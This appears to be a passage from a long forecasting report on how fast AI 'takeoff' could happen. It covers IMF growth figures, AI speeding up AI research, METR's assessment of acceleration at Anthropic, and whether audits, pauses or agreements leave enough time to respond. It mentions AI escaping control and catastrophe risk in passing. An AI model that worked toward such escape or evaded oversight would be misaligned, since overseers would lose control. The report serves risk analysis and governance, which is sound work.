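World growth in 2026 is further from 5 percent than it was in 2025. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that on 13 October the IMF forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, down from 3.5 percent the year before, and 3.4 percent for 2027. The IMF expected the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, to grow by 2.3 percent in both years. War in the Middle East has raised energy prices, and the IMF thinks AI investment has offset some of the damage, so the growth figure alone understates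 AI's contribution.

So far, though, AI is adding to growth mainly because companies are spending on chips, data centres and power stations. According to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026), widespread improvements in productivity have not yet appeared. Davidson's interval is about AI raising growth by doing work, whereas a building boom can raise output for a few years even if the AI turns out to be useless. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying that whether the boom will lead to faster productivity growth "remains to be seen".

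The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, more than twice Davidson's threshold. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, so Taiwan is growing quickly by selling the equipment for AI. The United States imports much of that equipment, and because GDP excludes imports, this cancels out part of the boost from AI investment. Anyone who follows Kokotajlo's advice to look at the most advanced countries should therefore check whether AI is producing the growth or only creating demand for hardware.

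Recovery from the war could also produce misleading figures. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink in 2026, then grow by 6.3 percent in 2027. Under Davidson's rule, that rebound wouldn't count towards the start milestone.

To reach 5 percent in 2027, the world economy would have to grow 1.6 percentage points faster than the IMF expects, or about $2 trillion in additional output in one year. There is no sign of this in the 2026 figures. But the forecast is weak evidence against a takeoff, because the IMF assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate. In its warning scenario, AI falls short of expectations. American shares could then fall by 20 percent, and by 2028 global growth could be 1.1 percent lower than in the main forecast.

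A growth rate of 3.4 percent is also a poor guide to how soon growth will reach 5 percent. That rise would take 13 months on the slower of the two invented paths and a little over three months on the faster one. At 3.4 percent, someone looking only at annual growth couldn't tell the two paths apart, or tell either of them from an ordinary year.

The 2026 figures make it harder for a takeoff in the next few years to count as slow by Christiano's test. If the IMF is right about 2026 and 2027, world output would have to grow by an average of 37 percent a year in 2028 and 2029 to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. Any one-year doubling that began before 2030 would therefore almost certainly make the takeoff fast. If superintelligence arrived within a year, as Christiano now thinks possible, and soon began to double world output every year, there would be no time for the four-year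 doubling he expected in 2018.

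## Correcting the interval for AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help develop their successors. If that help speeds up research, progress that used to take a year will take less. A forecaster who extends the past trend in a straight line, assuming that AI will keep improving at its old rate, will then overestimate the time between milestones.

### The progress multiplier

The usual correction is to divide the interval between the start and end milestones by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at a stated earlier rate. Suppose the interval would be three years at the earlier rate. If capabilities now improve 1.9 times as fast and continue at that pace, the interval is 3 divided by 1.9, or about 1.6 years.

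A constant multiplier is too cautious if better AI gives more help. Suppose instead that the multiplier starts at 1.9 and doubles every year. The progress made after *t* years, measured in years at the historical rate, is then

1.9 × (2^*t* − 1)/ln 2

This reaches 3 when *t* is about 1.1 years. Other starting values give these intervals, in years:

| Multiplier at the start | If it stays constant | If it doubles every year |
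|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Confusing a multiplier of 1.3 with one of 3 changes the interval by 16 months if the multiplier is constant, but by only about seven months if it doubles every year. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the multiplier's value today and how fast it is rising.

The correction applies only to an interval that leaves out AI's help with research. Davidson's three-year median already includes that help, because AI contributes to research in his simulations, so dividing the median by 1.9 would count it twice. If the time horizon of the latest models doubles every 3.6 months, that rate also includes AI's help, because developers used a great deal of AI assistance to build those models.

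Multipliers of the same size can also measure different things. The *AI 2027* forecasts compare progress in algorithms with what the same researchers would achieve without AI. A multiplier for overall progress will be smaller, because it also includes growth in training compute, which AI may do little to speed up. In Davidson's slides, better algorithms accounted for about 40 percent of the past growth in effective compute. If only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve more than three times as fast to bring the overall multiplier to 1.9.

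### When the feedback strengthens and when it fades

Whether the multiplier keeps rising depends on how much output each extra unit of research produces. Economists who model this use a parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research, so it takes less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one.

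If the first doubling takes six months, the next four follow like this:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.4 years |

Like the ever-shorter doublings of world output, an *r* above 1 can't last, because software must have some maximum efficiency. A fast takeoff is still possible if *r* is below 1. If automation made research ten times faster overnight, the first year could bring several years' worth of progress before diminishing returns slowed research down.

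Davidson's 2023 model used an *r* of 1.25 for algorithms, so the feedback looks strong enough to accelerate. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to

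(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the labour without adding chips raises progress by only 46 percent. It also reduces Davidson's *r* of 1.25 to an effective value of about 0.69 (1.25 × 0.55), so the feedback fades. The original *r* would have to be above 1.8 for the effective value to reach 1. A modest change in the assumed importance of experiments can therefore turn an accelerating takeoff into one that slows down.

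### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the size of the multiplier is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it.

Anthropic gave METR far more data than outsiders usually see. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the company's spending on AI agents, and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 important staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

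METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The estimate uses three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

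A single model can't establish such a trend. In Epoch AI's public index, for example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 4 points higher than the June version, but the uncertainty range for the later score was almost 9 points wide. METR's estimate is an average over the year, so if the acceleration built up gradually, the multiplier in October 2026 was higher than 1.9.

Taking all the evidence into account, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were "closer to 1.3x or 3x". Readers of the press coverage can easily confuse this range with the narrower one of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the statistical uncertainty in the benchmark trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives both ranges correctly, although its statement that the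 real figure could be between 1.3 and 3 is a little firmer than METR's wording, which does not present 1.3 or 3 as a limit.

The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. The index mostly contains work that can be checked automatically, so it may overstate improvement in work with vague goals. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. However, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

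An index point is not a natural unit either. If the points between an Automated Coder and superintelligence represent much harder progress than the points of 2026, a model could gain them at twice the old rate and still take many years to reach superintelligence.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but no faster than before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI contributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9 times the old rate, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

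Other causes probably mattered more at the beginning. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted so long. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few contributions entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

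Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the report of about 100 pages it submitted. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The hidden evidence could therefore be more detailed but no more conclusive.

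Tadepalli challenges the 80 percent figure on other grounds. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, they would have more ideas to test, and the company would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its largest training runs. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

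If research labour and research compute both grew by a factor of 1.9, Greenblatt's formula would give 1.9 times the progress. The extra labour alone would give 1.42 times, which accounts for just under half of the increase. AI can also fairly be credited with causing the growth in compute, since Anthropic would not have needed the new chips otherwise. But the interval depends on whether the acceleration can continue, and a company can't add chips as easily as it can start more copies of a model.

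A new training method can also produce a speed-up as large as the one METR found without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump in progress and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, they first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes many of them, and they can't easily account for a change that began in October 2025.

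In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos seemed to be ahead of the trend, but that it was only one model and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its lead. He thought it was too early to tell. METR's later data make that explanation less likely, because the faster trend continued through three more models and METR found no acceleration in training compute.

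### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published estimates rose quickly during the autumn. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, according to Infobae.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly caused by AI rather than by more compute or other inputs. METR uses a different baseline. If Anthropic's fastest early progress was quicker than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, a multiplier of 1.9 on METR's baseline would be smaller on Anthropic's.

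Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

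Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day its report appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the threshold.

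Other figures from inside the company are much larger than 1.9, mainly because they measure something narrower. Anthropic reported that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did before AI coding agents. The Decoder notes that Anthropic also called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Eight times as much code could produce less than twice as much software progress. Thomas Kwa argued in a note that METR (2026) published in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. In one common formula, the gain is the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the company's compute for experiments stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula would convert that gain into about 1.8 times the software progress. Kwa's calculation assumes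 that a line of code written by AI is worth as much as a line from before 2025. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, all these estimates are too high.

Employees' estimates are higher still. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, users of the best internal model estimated an average gain of around 12 times. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and because making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster.

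METR (2026) had already criticised a similar use of a survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's size and wording, and to how Anthropic interpreted it. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A forecaster who applies a multiplier only after full automation would miss that earlier speed-up.

Workers elsewhere report smaller gains. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI changes the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. With one wording, workers estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, so they expect the gain to keep growing but not to double in the coming year. METR gives reasons to think the real gains may be smaller than even these figures.

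A controlled experiment should be more reliable than a survey, but it has become hard to run. METR's trial compared software tasks done with and without AI. By February 2026, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI helps most, and METR (2026) considers its result a likely lower bound.

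### Forecasts from automated research to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* is a detailed example of how a multiplier shortens an interval. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long each step would take if humans did all the research and compute stayed fixed. They then assigned a progress multiplier to each milestone.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Multiplier at the start and end |
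|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 |

If the multiplier rises by a steady percentage for each unit of progress, the three steps take about 5, 4 and 2 months. The total is roughly ten months, close to the forecast of one year for the whole interval. If the multiplier stayed at 5 instead of rising, the same 118 years of human research would take almost 24 years.

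There is little evidence for either input. Nobody has observed a multiplier of 250, and an estimate that human researchers would need 95 years for a step is little more than an informed guess. Mowshowitz writes that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That is a reason to take the scenario's early stages more seriously, but a multiplier near 2 is little evidence about whether one of 2,000 is possible.

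The later AI Futures Model gives an interval of a year and a half from Automated Coder to TED-AI. This is not directly comparable with the *AI 2027* figure because it ends before superintelligence. In the model, compute for experiments is a serious constraint. Once AI has automated coding, more coding adds less and less, and further acceleration has to come from better research judgement, the skill of choosing experiments that are worth their compute. Takeoff is fast if the AI's judgement improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

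Kwa criticised the model in February 2026 for its sensitivity to the time-horizon trend. Its date for Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one setting, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the right value for that setting. The problem mostly affects the start date, but it also affects the length of takeoff, because a company that reached the milestone in 2049 would have a very different supply of chips and would already have used up many of the easier ideas. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the project forecast in its November 2026 update assuming no deliberate slowdown, those differences will have less time to build up.

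In a 2025 estimate for Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson and a colleague started from the moment AI can do all AI research. They gave about a 60 percent chance that this would produce more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in the same time. Their central assumptions were that automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast and that *r* would be 1.2, although they considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 possible. Their definition of *r* counts only cognitive work and holds the number of chips fixed, so multiplying it by 0.55 again would be wrong.

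The Forethought estimate is for an amount of progress, so converting it to an interval requires an assumption about how much progress separates automated research from superintelligence. If the gap is three years of progress at the historical rate, the estimate implies that takeoff would probably take less than a year. If the gap is 118 years, as in *AI 2027*, ten years of progress in one year would cover less than a tenth of it.

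Simple extrapolation gives the shortest interval. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year of November 2026 if the acceleration compounds. She calls this the naive extrapolation, and she did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted report. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead research inside Anthropic by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

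| Forecast | Interval | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year | A multiplier that rises from 5 to 2,000 |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder to TED-AI in a year and a half | How fast AI's research judgement improves |
| Forethought | At least three years of progress in the first year after automation (about 60 percent likely) | An initial speed-up of 8 and an *r* near 1.2 |
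| Cotra's naive extrapolation | November 2026 to superintelligence in less than a year | Acceleration that keeps compounding |

These forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post, Greenblatt helped with her modelling, and all of them use similar ideas about feedback. Their agreement on a short interval is therefore weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be.

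### Reasons to expect weaker feedback

The most direct counterevidence is Naam's finding that AI has improved at OpenAI's real research tasks more slowly than forecast. If higher benchmark scores add little useful research, a better model does not do much more to produce the next one, and the feedback is weak from the start. Anthropic's index could then rise at 1.9 times its old rate without bringing a Superhuman AI Researcher much closer.

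OpenAI and Anthropic might differ, and better agents get harder tasks, which may hide some of their progress. Still, Naam measured the kind of work the feedback depends on, while METR's 1.9 comes mainly from tasks whose answers are easy to check.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates three questions that these disagreements conflate: whether better AI supplies more research labour, whether that labour increases total research effort even though compute is limited, and whether that effort produces better AI. Weakness at any of these steps can stop the acceleration.

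He now thinks improvements in AI add much more research labour than he used to believe, the opposite of Naam's conclusion. He also thinks the same effort produces somewhat more progress than he expected, partly because new training methods made some advances easier. He changed his mind least about compute. Since research had already sped up about twofold without running short of chips, he rejects some economists' view that compute would prevent any large acceleration. But he had always thought it more plausible that the shortage would come later, and the new evidence doesn't rule that out.

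Tadepalli's argument, published 16 days after Davidson's, weakens even the conclusion about compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, the twofold speed-up doesn't show what extra labour can do when chips are scarce.

Some new algorithms might also work only in very large models. Researchers would need large training runs to discover or test these, so software progress would slow down whenever training runs stopped growing. Davidson says the data do not address this possibility. METR found no important bottleneck for the next 12 months, which is some evidence against it, but METR is not confident in that finding because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more detail during the assessment.

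Davidson therefore updated strongly towards an early date for fully automated research, but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. This distinction matters for the length of takeoff because an earlier start makes both milestones earlier and may leave the interval between them unchanged. The interval shortens only if feedback after the start milestone is stronger.

Researchers disagreed about the acceleration before METR's report and still do. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 a few months later. If engineering stands in for all research labour, a factor of 1.6 would make software progress only 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026,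 according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment now believe the speed-up is roughly twofold, but they still disagree among themselves.

AI researchers have long disagreed about what would happen if AI sped up AI research. When AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023 about the argument for an intelligence explosion, no answer from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely" got a majority. That survey is too old to show what researchers make of the evidence from 2026. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI agents do the research. Those models mostly take the strength of the feedback as an input, so they can't establish how strong it is.

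### Measuring the feedback directly

A twofold speed-up could occur whether the feedback is strengthening or fading. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how much each new generation of AI speeds up research when the number of chips stays the same, and how much more research each generation takes to develop than the one before.

Suppose each generation of AI takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each generation makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did, each interval between generations is three-quarters as long as the last, and takeoff accelerates. If each makes research only 1.2 times as fast, each interval is 25 percent longer than the last.

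An AI company could test this by giving several teams the same number of chips and the same goal, such as training a model to a fixed score with as little compute as possible. It would randomly assign each team to use the newest AI model, the previous one, or none. Public contests are a rougher test. METR has sorted the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But researchers can't learn from a small model whether the methods of frontier laboratories depend on scale.

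The test would also need projects without an automatic score, such as choosing which line of research to pursue for the next three months. Experts would judge the results without knowing which teams had used AI. If newer models sped up only the tasks with an automatic score, Naam's doubts about real research would still apply. If they sped up both kinds by a growing factor on the same chips, a straight-line interval would be very hard to defend.

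## Comparing the interval with the time needed to respond

Eighteen months is long enough for a company to train several new AI models, but it may be too short for a government to pass a law and enforce it. Whether a takeoff leaves enough time depends on what people need to do before it ends. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives several reasons why takeoff speed matters, and the relevant interval depends on the reason.

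Davidson wants to know how much warning people will get before the point of no return. In a faster takeoff, people have less time to respond, and fewer of them will be paying attention. Both his power-seeking metric and the one that starts with leaders' recognition measure this warning.

Takeoff speed also limits how long researchers can study AI that resembles the dangerous systems but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Davidson's third metric, the interval between two capability levels, measures this time better than the power-seeking metric, because such AI may exist long before any AI blatantly seeks power. The interval could start, for example, when models first make long-term plans without help and end when a model could cause a catastrophe.

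The third metric is also the most useful for judging whether power will become concentrated, provided the forecaster compares it with the leader's head start. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If the leader takes 18 months to go from a weaker capability to a stronger one, the rival will have had the weaker one for a year by then. If the leader takes four months, it gets the stronger capability two months before the rival gets the weaker one.

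Davidson also expects a slower takeoff to give weaker AI more time to change the world before AGI arrives, for instance by shifting the balance between cyberattack and defence. The interval between two levels of hacking ability, such as the 208 days between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one, roughly indicates how long a cyberdefence plan stays current.

### Calendar time or useful work

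In the forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Kovarik argues for measuring takeoff by how much alignment work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by calendar time. In his extreme example, the first human-level AI consists of simulated people who keep their human values. They could do so much work that humanity would stay in control even if superintelligence followed within days. In a less extreme example, automation might make every computer scientist 100 times as effective. Kovarik suggests counting safety papers or adding up the economic output that comes from humans, but only as rough examples of how to measure the work.

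A count of papers would mean little once AI can write them by the thousand. But the underlying idea is sound for research. Suppose AI doubles the pace of alignment research every six months during an 18-month takeoff. Researchers would do work that would have taken about 61 months at the original pace. Calendar time still matters, because if AI passed through the same levels in nine months, with the pace doubling every three, they would do only half as much, or about 30 months' worth.

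A commenter on the post adds that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and that people's output can change enormously in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War. The commenter concludes that we should want more clock time. That seems right for planning, because 61 months' worth of research may not be enough.

AI also can't speed up every part of a response equally. Suppose a safety rule needs 12 months of research, followed by 12 months in a legislature. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to 13.2, and even instant research would leave 12 months. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to negotiate and vote. Inspectors have to visit sites, and builders have to wait for equipment.

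Building trust between rivals may be the slowest part of a response, since each side has to watch the other keep its promises. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987, after four decades of rivalry.

The wait can also continue for years after a law passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

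### Adaptation buffers

An adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Defenders can use it to prepare before most attackers have the capability. If one company's AI learns to find unknown software flaws in January and anyone can run an equally good model by October, defenders have nine months to find and fix the flaws. OpenAI tried to preserve this buffer when it made the widely available version of Astra refuse advanced hacking tasks.

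A buffer can be much shorter than a takeoff. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's head start over its closest rival at four to eight months. If the rival caught up and then released its models for anyone to download, the buffer would last about as long as that head start. The buffer could end sooner if someone stole the leading country's model.

Ordinary adoption is a poor guide to how long this buffer gives defenders, because attackers don't need a regulator's approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and training. Experts disagree about whether such gaps will shrink.

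A buffer also gives no protection against the capability's first owner, or against AI that escapes control before release. One proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) could help by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

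### An 18-month law in an 18-month takeoff

Illinois' SB 315, an AI law signed in July 2026, requires audits from 2028, about 18 months later. The AI Futures Project also uses 18 months for a full-speed takeoff from Automated Coder to TED-AI, though it gives the figure only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain. The two periods are the same length by coincidence, and how much of the takeoff the audits would cover depends on when it begins. If it had begun in July 2026, it would end just as the audits start, but if it begins in January 2027, it will have six months left.

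Illinois acted without waiting for the Automated Coder. If another legislature waits, it might take three months to establish that the milestone has arrived, about as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic took. If passing a law then takes six months and companies get 18 months to prepare, the first audits would start 27 months after the milestone, nine months after a full-speed takeoff would have ended.

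Audits that began just before the end of a takeoff would not help much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a preprint by the economist Li Gan, models an 18-month takeoff in which AI advances through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, when three-quarters of the danger also falls. Audits would therefore have to start by month 15, and this legislature would have to begin the process a year before the Automated Coder arrived.

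The audits would also need consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework under which a government centre must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can release the model.

A government can gain time to respond by choosing an early trigger for action. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety policy respond to demonstrations of capability, while policy on jobs and training can wait for measurable effects on wages and employment. Waiting is reasonable for labour policy only if the disruption unfolds over years, and they acknowledge that they are assuming this.

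Governments can also do the slow work in advance. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for avoiding overregulation now while building the government's capacity to regulate competently later. If the legislature in our example had already passed its law and trained the auditors, only a month's notice would remain after the milestone was confirmed, and the response would take four months instead of 27.

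### How slowing down changes the interval

The 18-month interval assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another preprint, shows how much depends on that condition. His model assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, and that using four times as much for research makes progress twice as fast. The table applies his formula to different shares of computing power and compares the results with the 27-month response:

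| Share used for capability research | Length of takeoff | When the audits start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 18 months | 9 months after takeoff ends |
| 25 percent | 22 months | 5 months after takeoff ends |
| 10 percent | 28 months | 1 month before takeoff ends |
| 0.06 percent | 69 months | 42 months before takeoff ends |

Halving the research share adds only four months, because the lab's total computing power keeps growing. The table also assumes that the limit applies from the first day of takeoff, so a government would need to have it ready beforehand.

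The 10 percent row is close to a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, and the group assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research would. The group's other options include a temporary pause and a limit on each company's monthly risk, which outside assessors would estimate. It thinks the US government could already require some form of pacing, with little setup time.

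Three labs would choose to take 69 months if they agreed on one rule to maximise their combined payoff. They take 18 months when racing each other, but this figure is an input, because Gan sets the strength of competition so that each lab chooses to spend half of its computing power on capability research. He also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the labs' payoff leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone else. The difference between 18 and 69 months therefore only illustrates how much coordination could matter.

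When only one lab in the model slows down, its rivals slow partially, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from going faster as before.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a preprint about two competing firms, considers a different arrangement, in which safety, which could mean the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. The leading firm races until its AI is a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races. Under this arrangement, forecasting the interval would also require forecasting safety research.

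### Fitting safety research into the delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay. In its main example, each of three companies may run a risk of about 1.6 percent a month, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months.

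Without any safety research, operating the final model alone would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a lab put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the whole job would take 17.2 months, which fits into the 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. This calculation is a version of Kovarik's proposal, since it measures the interval by the protection that people can build in it.

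One policy that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the available computing power instead of half. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent. Customers would receive no service until month 30.

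These results depend on guesses. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this figure. Gan chose it because it fits the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict risk assessments could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan calls the magnitudes judgements rather than estimates, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent.

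A longer interval can increase risk in his model. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching takeoff to 30 months by restricting capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous AI models for longer.

People also disagree about the best time to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when rushing is most dangerous and stronger AI can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's main example, a year-long pause works best at the very start, because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

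Gan then supposes that stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to pause moves to the tenth month, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27 percent, from 30 percent for pausing at once. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how well safety methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones.

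### Responding to a broken agreement

If two countries agree to pause and one cheats, the other needs enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, also a preprint by Gan, assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and has less to copy as it gets closer.

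The leader must detect the breach and restart its own programme within that time. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time shrinks even though neither country's AI has improved. It is 8.6 months for a breach that begins a year into the pause and 5.7 months for one that begins after two years. If the follower cheats after a year and inspectors notice ten months later, the follower has already overtaken the leader, although the same delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause.

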